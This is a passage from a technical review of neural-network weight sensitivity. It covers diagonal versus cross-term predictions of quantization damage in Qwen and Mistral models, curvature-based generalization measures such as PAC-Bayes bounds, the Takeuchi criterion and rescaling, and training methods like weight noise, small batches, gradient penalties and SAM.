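The cross terms cancel on average if the signs of the rounding errors are unrelated to the signs of the gradients. If a tensor has 100 weights and each product of gradient and rounding error has a size of 0.01, the sum of the squared products is 0.01. The square of the summed products is also 0.01 on average if their signs are random, but it is 1, which is 100 times larger, if all the signs agree.

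In the three smaller models, including the cross terms changed the prediction by at most 5%, so the diagonal approximation was very good. For int4 in Qwen3-32B, including them multiplied the prediction by 3.6. With them included, the measured KL at a quarter of the full rounding error was within 7% of the untrimmed prediction. Adding the interactions between different tensors made no further difference.

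Almost all of the excess came from a single tensor in the last layer, whose predicted damage grew 32-fold when the cross terms were included. Two of its 25,600 input columns accounted for 91% of the excess. A follow-up experiment confirmed that this tensor was responsible. Rounding it alone caused a KL of 196 nats per sequence, about as much as rounding the whole model, while rounding everything else caused only 27 nats.

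Stochastic rounding of the same tensor made the cross terms disappear, as the theory predicts for errors with random signs. Lu and Ni could not explain why the errors from ordinary rounding had lined up with the gradients. They found no sign that int4 had shrunk the tensor's weights by rounding many of them to zero, which was the explanation they had expected.

The diagonal approximation can therefore fail badly in one model even when it is almost perfect in similar ones. Checking for this takes little extra work, because the same backward pass provides the gradients for both formulas. All these tests use simple rounding, so they don't cover methods that adjust some weights to make up for errors in others.

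The failure matters less for allocating bits. Lu and Ni found that allocations based on the two formulas used the same format for 88% to 94% of the tensors in Qwen3-32B. The difference was important only when the limit on damage was loose. The allocation based on the diagonal formula then used int4 for the whole model, which would have caused about 3.5 times the permitted damage. The allocation based on the formula with cross terms used int8 for the one harmful tensor, which added only 0.02 bits per weight to the model's size.

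### Models that switch between experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network called a router chooses which groups of weights, or experts, process each token. A tiny change in the router's scores can switch a token to a different expert and change the output abruptly. The loss is not smooth at such a switch, and derivatives at the original weights don't account for it.

Lu and Ni found signs of this in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the loss were quadratic, shrinking the int8 rounding errors to a quarter of their size would reduce the KL sixteenfold. It fell only about 2.4-fold, while the share of expert choices that changed fell from 11.7% to 6.6%. The measured KL was 4.1 times the prediction with the full int8 errors and 27 times the prediction with the quarter-size errors, so the predictions got worse as the errors shrank. With int4, which has larger rounding errors, the measured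 KL was 1.09 times the prediction.

The result suggests that a prediction can look accurate for coarse rounding and still be far too low for fine rounding. But it comes from only one model, and the test was formally inconclusive because it relied on Qwen3-32B as a control, and the int4 prediction had failed for that model.

### A test on an unseen model

Lu and Ni combined what they had learned into an automatic procedure that computes gradients in 32-bit arithmetic, includes the cross terms within each tensor, and drops the top 5% of sequences. They predicted that the measured KL would fall between 0.75 and 1.5 times the procedure's estimate, then tested this on Mistral-7B-v0.3, from a model family they hadn't used before.

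The tests covered each format on the whole model and three mixtures of formats. For the mixtures, the procedure chose a format for each layer to keep the KL below a half, a quarter or an eighth of the value predicted for int4. KL values are in nats per 256-token sequence.

| Format | Predicted KL | Measured KL | Measured above predicted by | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Int8 | 0.115 | 0.127 | 11% | 8.00 |
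| Fp8 | 0.459 | 0.473 | 3% | 8.00 |
| Int4 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 12% | 4.12 |
| Mixture, limit of a half | 3.31 | 3.58 | 8% | 6.55 |
| Mixture, limit of a quarter | 1.64 | 1.74 | 6% | 7.28 |
| Mixture, limit of an eighth | 0.836 | 0.891 | 7% | 7.64 |

All six measurements fell within the predicted range, and all three mixtures stayed below their limits. Every prediction was too low, but by no more than 12%, even though the damage varied almost a hundredfold. Computing the gradients took eight minutes on one processor.

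The number of sequences mattered more here than it did for *SqueezeLLM*. In a trial with eight sequences, the measured KL of the mixtures was 1.20 to 1.41 times the prediction. With so few sequences, some layers look less sensitive than they are, and the procedure tends to choose those layers for int4. With 256 sequences, this effect shrank to about 2%.

Mistral was an easy case for the diagonal approximation. No tensor had errors strongly aligned with its gradients, and all six measurements also fell within the range predicted by the simpler formula without cross terms. The KL was only a rough guide to task performance. Rounding to int4 caused about 95 times as much KL as rounding to int8, but the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell only from 75.0% to 73.2%.

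## Do networks with low sensitivity generalise better?

A low expected squared gradient is not a reliable sign that a network will do well on new data. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) trained more than 5,000 networks for *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime*. In the larger networks, the sum of I(w) over all weights had no correlation with the generalisation gap, which is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. Most theoretical arguments for a link concern curvature and also need other information, such as the size of the weights or the variance of the gradients. In some experiments, measures that include such information have predicted which networks generalise better, mainly among networks trained in the same way.

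### Flat solutions need fewer bits

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a flat minimum corresponds to a simple network, because its weights need only be specified roughly. According to *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, many later papers conjecture that such networks are less likely to overfit.

Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1 and has curvature H, and we can accept a rise of ε in the loss. An error of δ in the weight raises the loss by ½Hδ², so the largest acceptable error is √(2ε/H). For ε = 0.0001, a weight with curvature 2 can be wrong by 0.01. Describing it that precisely takes log₂(1/0.01) = 6.6 bits. A weight with curvature 0.02 can be wrong by 0.1 and needs only 3.3 bits.

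Short descriptions help because there are few of them. At most 2ᵏ networks have a description of k bits, and if k is small, it is unlikely that any of them fits a large training set by luck. For a loss between 0 and 1 and m training examples, a standard result is that, with 95% probability, the gap for every such network is at most

√((k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2m)

With 50,000 examples, a description of 10,000 bits limits the gap to 0.26. A description of a million bits gives a limit of 2.6, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. The result also requires us to choose the coding scheme before seeing the training data.

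### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds use random noise instead of rounding. They compare two probability distributions over networks: a prior P, chosen before seeing the data, and a posterior Q, which may depend on the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, with 95% probability,

average loss on new data ≤ average training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(40√m)) / 2m)

Both averages are over networks drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q lies from P.

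Cheng and colleagues show how curvature enters this bound. Let Q be the trained weights plus independent Gaussian noise of variance s², and let P be the same noise centred on zero. The noise raises the average training loss by about ½s² tr(H), and KL(Q‖P) is Σwᵢ²/(2s²). More noise therefore increases the first term of the bound and decreases the second. At a flat solution tr(H) is small, so more noise can be added for the same increase in loss, and the bound can be tighter.

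Suppose there are 50,000 examples and the squared weights add up to 100. If tr(H) is 10, the best noise level is about 0.13, and the bound lies 0.26 above the training loss of the undisturbed network. If tr(H) is 1,000, the best noise level is about 0.03, and the bound lies 1.19 above the training loss, which is no guarantee at all. (Choosing the noise level after training adds a small correction, which this example ignores.)

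The bound applies to the average error of networks made by adding noise to the trained weights, not to the error of the trained network itself. It depends on the size of the weights as much as on the curvature of the loss. Because it is only an upper limit on the error, a sharp network may still generalise well.

Another family of bounds uses the variance of the gradient, which is the part of I(w) that remains at a minimum of the loss. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) bounds the generalisation gap partly by how far batch gradients deviate from the average gradient over all possible data. This bound depends on the whole course of training, whereas I(w) describes only the final weights.

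### The Takeuchi criterion

The Takeuchi information criterion, published in 1976, estimates the gap itself. For N training examples, the estimate is

gap ≈ (1/N) tr(H⁻¹C)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. For a single weight, this is C/(NH).

To see why, let θ* be the weight with the lowest average loss on new data. The slope at θ* averages zero over all possible data, but its average over N training examples is random with variance C/N. Training removes this slope by moving the weight a distance of slope/H, so the trained weight differs from θ* by a random amount with variance C/(NH²). The move raises the average loss on new data by ½H × C/(NH²) = C/(2NH) and lowers the training loss by the same amount, so the gap between the two losses is C/(NH).

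The earlier example of estimating people's average height shows this exactly. The loss is ½(x − θ)², the curvature H is 1, and C is the variance of the heights, 100 square centimetres. With 50 people, the expected loss is 49 on the training data and 51 on new people. The gap of 2 equals 100/50. The curvature is 1 whatever the variance, so curvature alone can't predict the gap.

Noisy gradients (large C) move the trained weights away from the best ones, while high curvature (large H) limits how far they move. For a given C, the criterion therefore predicts a smaller gap at a sharper minimum, contrary to the usual claim that flatter minima generalise better. Naganuma and colleagues similarly argue that a sharp direction may be harmless if the gradient has little variance along it, and that a flat direction can do harm if the variance is high.

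If C equalled H, H⁻¹C would be the identity matrix and its trace would be the number of weights, n. The estimate would then be n/N for every solution, which is the older Akaike information criterion. Replacing curvature with squared gradients in this formula would therefore discard all information about how the two differ.

### Does the criterion match real gaps?

Thomas and colleagues first tested the criterion on networks with one hidden layer, trained on 2,000 images of house numbers. They varied the number of hidden units and the share of random labels. The criterion matched the generalisation gap more closely than the Akaike criterion or the network's sensitivity to its inputs did.

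They then used the wider collection of small networks in which they had compared H, F and C. The Takeuchi criterion tracked the gap much better than the trace of H, though they show this only in plots, without correlation coefficients. Replacing H with F made almost no difference. The simpler ratio tr(C)/tr(F) needs no matrix inverse and worked best for large gaps, but tended to overestimate small ones.

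These tests used H and C computed on test images, whose labels can already be used to measure the generalisation gap directly. C also rises when a network makes confident mistakes on those images, so the criterion and the gap may agree partly because both depend on the same errors.

*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) raises a related criticism of the simpler ratio. These datasets have few classes, so the many small eigenvalues dominate the traces, and the ratio doesn't measure how well the network separates the classes. The paper proves that in multinomial logistic regression, a simple classifier, these small eigenvalues grow with the misclassification rate.

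Naganuma and colleagues extended the test to 12 architectures and four datasets, using networks with up to 134 million weights. Their theory applies near the "neural tangent kernel" regime, in which a network is so wide that training barely moves its weights and its output is almost a linear function of them. They used the number of weights per training example as a rough indicator of this regime.

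The criterion correlated well with the gap in networks with many weights per example. In a small three-layer nonlinear network with 0.02 weights per example, the correlation was negative, even with the matrices computed exactly. But networks without nonlinear activations showed a high correlation at the same ratio, so the ratio alone does not explain the negative correlation.

In the larger networks, the traces of H, F and C taken alone did not correlate with the generalisation gap. This is the most direct evidence against using total sensitivity to predict generalisation, because tr(C) is the sum of I(w) over all weights. These networks were trained without batch normalisation or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), so the result may not hold for more typical training.

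The criterion may not suit large language models either. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that such models have many weights per example, which would favour the criterion. However, the scaling study they cite recommends about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 0.05 weights per token.

### Rescaling a network without changing it

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) argues that most notions of flatness are problematic for deep networks. If we multiply the weights and biases entering a ReLU unit by a positive number a, its output is multiplied by a. Dividing the outgoing weights by a then restores the network's original output on every input. The slopes along the incoming weights are now a times smaller, so their I(w) is a² times smaller, while the I(w) of the outgoing weights is a² times larger.

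Suppose a network outputs w₂ × max(0, w₁x), both weights are 1, and x is always 1. Suppose also that the squared slope of the loss with respect to the output averages 1. Then I(w) is 1 for each weight, and the total is 2. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 changes their I(w) to 0.01 and 100, so the total becomes 100.01. The network's predictions don't change, so its generalisation gap doesn't either. The curvature along each weight changes by the same factor as I(w), so measures of flatness can also change while the generalisation gap stays the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* adds that the same rescaling works for networks without nonlinear activations and for several relatives of ReLU networks.

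Multiplying the first layer's weights by a and dividing the second's by a changes the total from A + B to A/a² + Ba², where A and B are the two layers' original totals. Rescaling can therefore raise the total without limit but can't lower it below 2√(AB), so a high total may only reflect how the weights are scaled.

The objection applies to predicting generalisation, but not to predicting robustness to weight noise. If a chip adds equal noise to both weights, the expected squared change in the loss is 50 times larger in the rescaled network.

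*Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) explains why the objection is compatible with PAC-Bayes theory. Rewriting both distributions in new parameters leaves the KL divergence unchanged, but flatness can change. If we rescale the noise and the prior together with the weights, the bound stays the same. If we rescale only the weights, keeping equal noise and a fixed prior, the sum of squared weights in the example rises from 2 to 100.01 and the bound becomes looser. However, a loose upper bound doesn't imply a large generalisation gap.

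The exact Takeuchi criterion is also unaffected by rescaling, which changes H and C by factors that cancel in tr(H⁻¹C). The approximation tr(C)/tr(F) generally changes, because rescaling gives some layers more influence on both traces.

### Adjusting for scale

A simple reply to the objection is to use w²I(w), which suits noise proportional to each weight's size. In the example, this is 1 for both weights before and after rescaling. Cheng and colleagues use the equivalent for curvature, Σwᵢ²Hᵢᵢ.

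This adjustment doesn't account for every way of changing the weights that leaves a network's outputs the same. Suppose two hidden units have identical incoming weights, so that only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then give the same outputs as 10 and −9. If I(w) is 1 for each of these weights, the sum of w²I(w) is 0.5 in the first case and 181 in the second.

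Multiplying curvature or I(w) by w² also doesn't remove the effect of confidence. If a network already classifies every training image correctly, enlarging its last layer makes it more confident without changing its decisions. Curvature and I(w) then shrink much faster than w² grows, so the network still looks flatter.

Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, adapt another scale-adjusted measure, relative flatness, to image classifiers. They consider only the last convolutional layer, whose outputs the network averages over the image and converts into probabilities. For one image, the trace of the Hessian for that layer is exactly

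Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) × ‖φ‖²

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and φ is the average input to the layer. They combine this kind of curvature with the layer's weights to account for rescaling, and report a strong positive correlation with the gap.

The curvature term in relative flatness still falls as predictions become more confident. The theory behind the measure also assumes that inputs with similar internal features usually have the same label. A network can be flat without meeting this assumption, so even in this theory flatness alone is not enough for good generalisation.

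### The large comparisons

Jiang and colleagues carried out the first very large comparison in 2019, testing over 40 measures on more than 10,000 trained networks. They scored each measure by how well it ranked the networks by generalisation, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relationship. Cheng and colleagues report that two measures combining sharpness with the size of the weights scored 0.360 and 0.398, which means they ordered about 68% and 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the size of the weights changed the results little. According to Naganuma and colleagues, Jiang's study also found that gradient-based measures had potential, but that the usefulness of gradient variance depended on the architecture.

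Dziugaite and colleagues argued in 2020 that averaging scores in this way can hide failures, and that researchers should judge a measure by whether it works across different settings. A measure that orders 90% of pairs correctly in one setting and 46% in another averages 68%, even though it does worse than guessing in the second.

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the relationship between sharpness and generalisation was weaker and less robust than earlier studies had suggested. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* notes that even measures unaffected by rescaling failed to capture this relationship in their experiments. Rescaling is therefore not the only reason that sharpness predicts generalisation poorly.

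### Networks trained in the same way

Cheng and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had lost information by merging sharpness and complexity into one number, so they tested the two together without choosing a formula to combine them. In each of 12 set-ups, they fixed the dataset, the architecture and the training algorithm, and trained at least 48 networks with different settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. They kept only networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less.

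The table compares three of their measures. "Curvature" is Σwᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. "Large noise" is the average rise in training loss when each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. "Output size" is the overall size of the network's scores, before softmax, on a fixed set of images. A measure ranks a pair of networks wrongly if the one with the lower value has the larger gap. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The last column counts only pairs in which large noise and output size are both lower for the same network.

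| Set-up | Curvature | Large noise | Output size | Large noise and output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 24.1% | 2.8% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
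| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| Vision transformer without layer normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 39.4% | 32.0% | 17.2% | 12.8% |

Curvature was worse than chance at predicting which of two networks had the smaller generalisation gap in six of the eight set-ups. With the standard vision transformer, the flatter network had the larger gap in 85% of pairs. Confidence is a likely reason, since a more confident network has lower curvature on training images it gets right and higher loss on test images it gets wrong.

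Measuring sensitivity with large noise worked better than measuring curvature in every set-up. Noise of half a weight's size is far too large for second derivatives at the trained weights to describe its effect on the loss. Similarly, Borders and colleagues found in their work on defective chips that sensitivity ranked networks correctly when measured at heavily disturbed weights, but not when measured at the original weights.

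The combination has the lowest error rate in seven of the eight set-ups, partly because it leaves out pairs on which the two measures disagree. For ResNet18 with batch normalisation, the measures are wrong in 13.3% and 25.7% of pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 3.4% of pairs and both right in 64.4%, so the error rate among pairs where they agree would be 5%. The actual rate is lower, at 1.5%. In WideResNet without batch normalisation, combining the large-noise measure with output size didn't help.

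Output size may predict the generalisation gap mainly because it reflects how confident the network is. Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in loss, and a wrong answer has a loss of 4.6 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, but 9.2 if it gives 0.0001. Two networks that make the same number of mistakes can therefore have very different gaps. Repeating the comparison with accuracy instead of loss would show how much of the result depends on confidence.

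The study did not test squared gradients. All its networks fit their training data almost perfectly, and for such networks I(w) shrinks even faster than curvature as confidence rises. We therefore expect w²I(w), computed on training images, to rank these networks at least as poorly as curvature did.

### Networks trained in different ways

Comparing networks across set-ups is harder. Cheng and colleagues combined large noise with the size of the weights, and the error rate was between 3.0% and 6.0% within each of the four CIFAR-10 set-ups in the table. It rose to 29.9% when they pooled the same 152 networks.

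Using output size instead of weight size largely removed this problem. The error rate was 2.1% in the pool of 152 networks and 2.7% in a pool of 223 that also included both versions of WideResNet. It rose to 6.6% in a pool of CIFAR-10 networks trained with two different algorithms. Output size works better across architectures partly because it depends only on the function the network computes, not on how its weights represent that function.

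Singh and colleagues help to explain why curvature is hard to compare across set-ups. They studied networks of L layers without nonlinear activations, trained with squared error. If the network fits its labels perfectly, its layers are balanced in scale, and its input features are uncorrelated and equally spread, then the largest curvature is

L × X^(1/L) × α^(1 − 1/L)

where X is the average squared size of each input feature and α is the share of examples in the most common class.

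Suppose a network has two layers and 10% of examples belong to the most common class. If X is 1, the largest curvature is 2 × √0.1 = 0.63. Multiplying every input by 10 raises X to 100 and the curvature to 6.3, although the task is the same. If X stays at 1, raising the share of the most common class from 10% to 50% raises the curvature from 0.63 to 1.41, although such a dataset should if anything be easier to learn. We can't simply use the formula to correct for these differences, because in experiments with ordinary image data, whose features are correlated, the curvature did not vary consistently with class share.

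### Where networks store memorised examples

Sensitivity also varies between directions within one network, and this variation is related to what the network has memorised. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-20 image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs plus 500 randomly labelled images of random noise. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so it must have memorised the noise images.

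For each layer, they computed F exactly and found its eigenvectors, which are directions in the space of the layer's weights. They then kept only the part of the weights along the k most sensitive directions. In the first layer, keeping 45 directions preserved nearly all of the accuracy on training and test photographs, but the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together as k increased, so the method could not separate the two kinds of image.

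The averaging in F may explain this. A direction with a squared slope of 1 on all 50,000 examples has an average of 1, while a direction with that squared slope on one example and zero on the rest has an average of 0.00002. Directions that help the network with many images therefore tend to have higher sensitivity than directions that store a single image. A flat direction may thus contain memorised detail, and removing it could erase what the network learned from rare cases while barely changing the average loss.

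The pattern was less clear when Bernstein and colleagues trained another network on photographs with 10% of the labels changed at random. Keeping only the most sensitive directions of the first layer again reduced memorisation more than general accuracy, and the network recovered some of the true labels. In a later convolutional layer, the separation was clear only when they computed F from correctly labelled images. When they applied the method to all layers at once, it also worked only with correctly labelled data. Removing the effect of wrong labels this way would therefore require examples with labels known to be correct.

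They also trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. When there were few training rules, the transformers first learned to handle new rules, then lost much of this ability as they memorised the training rules. Keeping only the sensitive directions of one feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules but reduced performance on the memorised ones. Doing the same to that block's attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the input, reduced performance on both new and memorised rules.

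A linear model shows when such a removal should help. Suppose there are n training examples, r useful features and d irrelevant ones, and errors in the labels add noise of variance v. Fitting all the features and then deleting the irrelevant ones lowers the expected squared error on new data by

v × d / (n − r − d − 1)

With 10 useful and 100 irrelevant features, the reduction is 0.11v for 1,000 examples and 1.12v for 200. In practice, weak useful features can share directions with the irrelevant ones, so deleting low-sensitivity directions also removes useful information. In that version of the model, deleting some directions helps only when more than a few labels are wrong.

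## What in training raises or lowers the sensitivity?

Training with noisy weights, small batches, high learning rates or sharpness-aware minimisation generally makes a network less sensitive to changes in its weights. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training makes it more sensitive, which may explain much of the fragility that long pretraining causes in language models. Experiments that change sensitivity deliberately are better evidence of cause than correlations between finished networks. Their results still need careful interpretation, because a penalty on sensitivity also changes how a network learns in other ways.

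### Adding noise to the weights

A direct way to make a network tolerate noise is to train it with noise. At each step, the training software adds a random disturbance to the weights, computes the gradient at the disturbed weights and uses it to update the undisturbed ones. For small independent noise with variance s², the earlier Taylor expansion gives the loss being minimised:

E[L(w + δ)] ≈ L(w) + ½ s² tr(H)

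Training with weight noise adds a penalty to the loss of half the noise variance times the trace of the Hessian. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a trace of 100, and another has a loss of 0.12 and a trace of 10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 raises their average losses to 0.225 and 0.1325, so training favours the flatter solution. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the averages are 0.105 and 0.1205, so training favours the sharper one.

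In 1994, Murray and Edwards expanded the training loss in this way and predicted that weight noise would improve both fault tolerance and performance on new data. Their simulations of small networks supported the prediction. Training on random defect maps uses the same idea, but the weight changes are too large for the expansion to hold.

### Small batches act as a penalty

Ordinary training also contains a hidden penalty on squared gradients. Each step changes the weights by −ηG, where G is the batch gradient and η is the learning rate. The step follows the slope at its starting point, although the slope changes along the way. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, give the standard correction for this when each step uses the whole dataset. The steps closely follow the smooth path

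dw/dt = −∇L − (η/2) H∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the average loss. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the sum of the squared slopes, this is the path of steepest descent on L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². For example, if a single weight has curvature 1 and its minimum at zero, a step with η = 0.2 multiplies the weight by 0.8. Following the uncorrected path for the same time multiplies it by 0.819, and following the corrected path multiplies it by 0.803.

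*Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* cites work by Barrett and Dherin and by Smith and colleagues showing that training on batches similarly penalises the squared gradient of each batch. For batches of B independently drawn examples, the earlier formula for squared batch gradients turns the average penalty into

(η/4) × (Σᵢ ḡᵢ² + (1/B) Σᵢ Var[gᵢ(x)])

At a minimum of the loss, the mean slopes ḡᵢ are zero and the penalty is η/(4B) times tr(C), the sum of the expected squared gradients. Reducing the batch from 1,024 examples to 32 at the same learning rate makes this part of the penalty 32 times larger. The derivation assumes a small learning rate, so it is only a rough guide to real training.

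*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) compared these batch sizes on CIFAR-10, using a convolutional network with about 814,000 weights. The large-batch network's largest curvature was almost 12 times higher than the small-batch network's (2.24 versus 0.19), and its test accuracy was lower (84.2% versus 85.8%). The table shows how much Gaussian weight noise raised each network's training loss.

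| Standard deviation of noise | Rise in loss, batch of 32 | Rise in loss, batch of 1,024 | Ratio of the two rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.9% | 3.4% | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 3.3% | 11.8% | 3.6 |
| 0.002 | 23.6% | 52.3% | 2.2 |
| 0.005 | 158% | 1,932% | 12.2 |
| 0.01 | 5,354% | 46,205% | 8.6 |

The large-batch network did worse at every noise level, but these percentages are hard to interpret. Each is relative to that network's own training loss, which is close to zero because networks trained this way classified every training image correctly. If the small-batch network had a loss of 0.001 and the large-batch network a loss of 0.0001, rises of 158% and 1,932% would add nearly equal amounts, 0.0016 and 0.0019.

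Johannsen treats the rises in loss as confirmation of the difference in curvature. The ratio between the rises is about 12 at a noise level of 0.005, which matches that difference, but this is probably a coincidence. The rise caused by random noise depends on the trace rather than on the largest curvature, and the ratio is only between 1.8 and 3.6 at the three lowest noise levels. The large-batch network's loss also rose 37-fold when the noise went from 0.002 to 0.005, whereas a quadratic loss would have risen about sixfold, so the noise had already moved the network outside the range where curvature predicts the rise well.

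The implicit penalty also predicts a smaller difference than Johannsen found. The listed learning rates are 0.005 for batches of 32 and 0.08 for batches of 1,024, so η/B is only twice as large for the small batches.

### Penalising squared gradients directly

If small batches and high learning rates help because they penalise squared gradients, adding the penalty explicitly should help too. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* by penalising the trace of F. For each batch, they drew labels from the network's own predictions, computed the batch gradient with those labels, and added a multiple of its square to the loss. This squared gradient averages to tr(F)/B.

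They first trained image classifiers with learning rates 10 to 30 times below the best value, which made tr(F) rise sharply early in training and reduced test accuracy by up to nine percentage points. The penalty made up for the lost accuracy. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 71.3% with the low learning rate, 76.9% with the best one, and 79.7% with the low learning rate plus the penalty. At the best learning rate, the penalty raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.0% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, but made little difference in two of the other four tests.

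Penalising squared batch gradients computed with the actual labels, which is closer to penalising I(w), worked less well in four of five tests at the low learning rate. One reason may be that the mean slopes are large early in training, so this penalty mostly slows learning.

Final accuracy was significantly lower when Jastrzębski and colleagues introduced the penalty late in training. In another experiment, they trained two networks for 20 passes through the data, one with settings that kept tr(F) low and one without. They then continued training from each network in eight separate runs, all with the same settings. The runs that started with a low tr(F) were more likely to end at flat minima, so early training affects the final curvature even when later settings are the same.

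The penalty may improve generalisation partly by limiting what the network memorises. When a quarter of the CIFAR-100 training labels were wrong, the penalty raised one network's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%. Examples with wrong labels had larger gradients, and the penalty slowed learning on them more than on correctly labelled examples. The experiments show that the penalty improves generalisation, but not that a flatter final solution is the reason.

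Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, tested which penalty reproduces the benefit of small batches. They trained image classifiers with batches of 5,120, divided each batch into groups of 128, and penalised the average squared gradient of the groups. They also tried penalties on the gradients of the network's outputs, which don't depend on how wrong each prediction is. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18.

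| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 92.3% | 71.0% | 39.6% | 93.7% |
| Batches of 5,120 | 90.0% | 66.5% | 27.7% | 90.4% |
| With penalty, actual labels | 92.0% | 70.2% | 37.8% | 92.8% |
| With penalty, labels drawn from the model | 91.8% | 71.2% | 40.3% | 93.7% |
| With penalty on output slopes, random class weights | 90.5% | 66.4% | 26.1% | 92.1% |

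Penalising squared gradients of the loss recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. Penalising output slopes recovered little, which suggests that the weighting by prediction error matters.

The benefit also depended on group size. With groups of 2,560, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 64.2% with actual labels and 65.4% with labels drawn from the model, both below training without a penalty. In larger groups, the variance between examples contributes less to the squared gradient, so the mean slope makes up a larger share. Novack and colleagues retuned the strength of the penalty, but that can't correct this shift. The shift also doesn't explain the low accuracy with labels drawn from the model, for which the mean slope is zero, so there must be another cause as well.

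Rescaling each large-batch gradient to the length of a small-batch one also recovered the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, without imitating the squared gradients of small-batch training. ResNet-18 reached about 92.1% this way. The same method reached only 68.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.2% for small batches. Imitating those squared gradients is therefore not the only way to generalise well, but a method that works on CIFAR-10 may not work on harder datasets.

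### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, trains a network to have a low loss at the worst nearby setting of its weights. Finding the worst setting exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient G of the loss on a batch.
2. Move the weights a fixed distance ρ along G, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this point.
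4. Return to the original weights and update them using the second gradient.

Suppose two weights have curvatures of 10 and 1, and the slope along each is 1. With ρ = 0.1, SAM first moves each weight by 0.071, so the slopes become 1.71 and 1.07. The update is therefore 71% larger than usual along the sharp direction and only 7% larger along the flat one. To first order, the second gradient is the gradient of L + ρ‖∇L‖, so SAM approximately penalises the length of the gradient. SAM takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

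The batch size affects which kind of curvature SAM reduces. Researchers think it reduces the trace of H with one example per batch and the largest curvature with the full dataset, according to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026). Like SAM, the method of Tsai and colleagues trains for the worst case, but it uses their bound on how far weight changes can shift the margin between labels.

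### Why similar penalties give different results

SAM, weight noise and gradient penalties all appear to penalise curvature, but SAM often improves generalisation and the other two often don't. *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) attributes this difference to the part of H that F omits, which is the prediction errors multiplied by the curvature of the network's outputs.

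Image classifiers using two activation functions, ReLU and its smooth relative GELU, both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet when trained without a penalty on the length of the gradient. Increasing the penalty, up to a strength of 0.1, improved the GELU networks and harmed the ReLU ones. Minimising this penalty requires the product H∇L, and part of the Hessian H depends on the second derivative of the activation function. For ReLU, this derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the software omits the effect of units switching on or off.

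To test this explanation, they changed only the second derivative that the software used. Giving ReLU an artificial second derivative made the penalty work nearly as well as it did with GELU, and setting GELU's to zero made it work as poorly as it did with ReLU. SAM worked with both functions. It takes a step of finite size, so it can capture the effect of crossing a kink without calculating a second derivative.

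Dauphin and colleagues then compared three ways of reducing curvature: weight noise, a penalty on tr(H), and a penalty on the trace of the Gauss–Newton part alone, which equals tr(F). The penalty on tr(F) raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%, while the other two gave little improvement. They conclude that penalising the rest of H does harm, because it helps the network learn new features. A penalty based on squared gradients may therefore be better for generalisation than one based on the true curvature.

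The explanation is incomplete for ReLU networks. As they note, the omitted part in practice has a zero diagonal in these networks, so tr(H) and tr(F) should be equal and the two penalties should have the same average effect. Some of the results could be due to one estimate being noisier than the other. They also measured only accuracy. An engineer who expects noisy weights may still prefer to train with noise, because this minimises the loss that the noisy network will have.

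### Longer pretraining makes models more fragile

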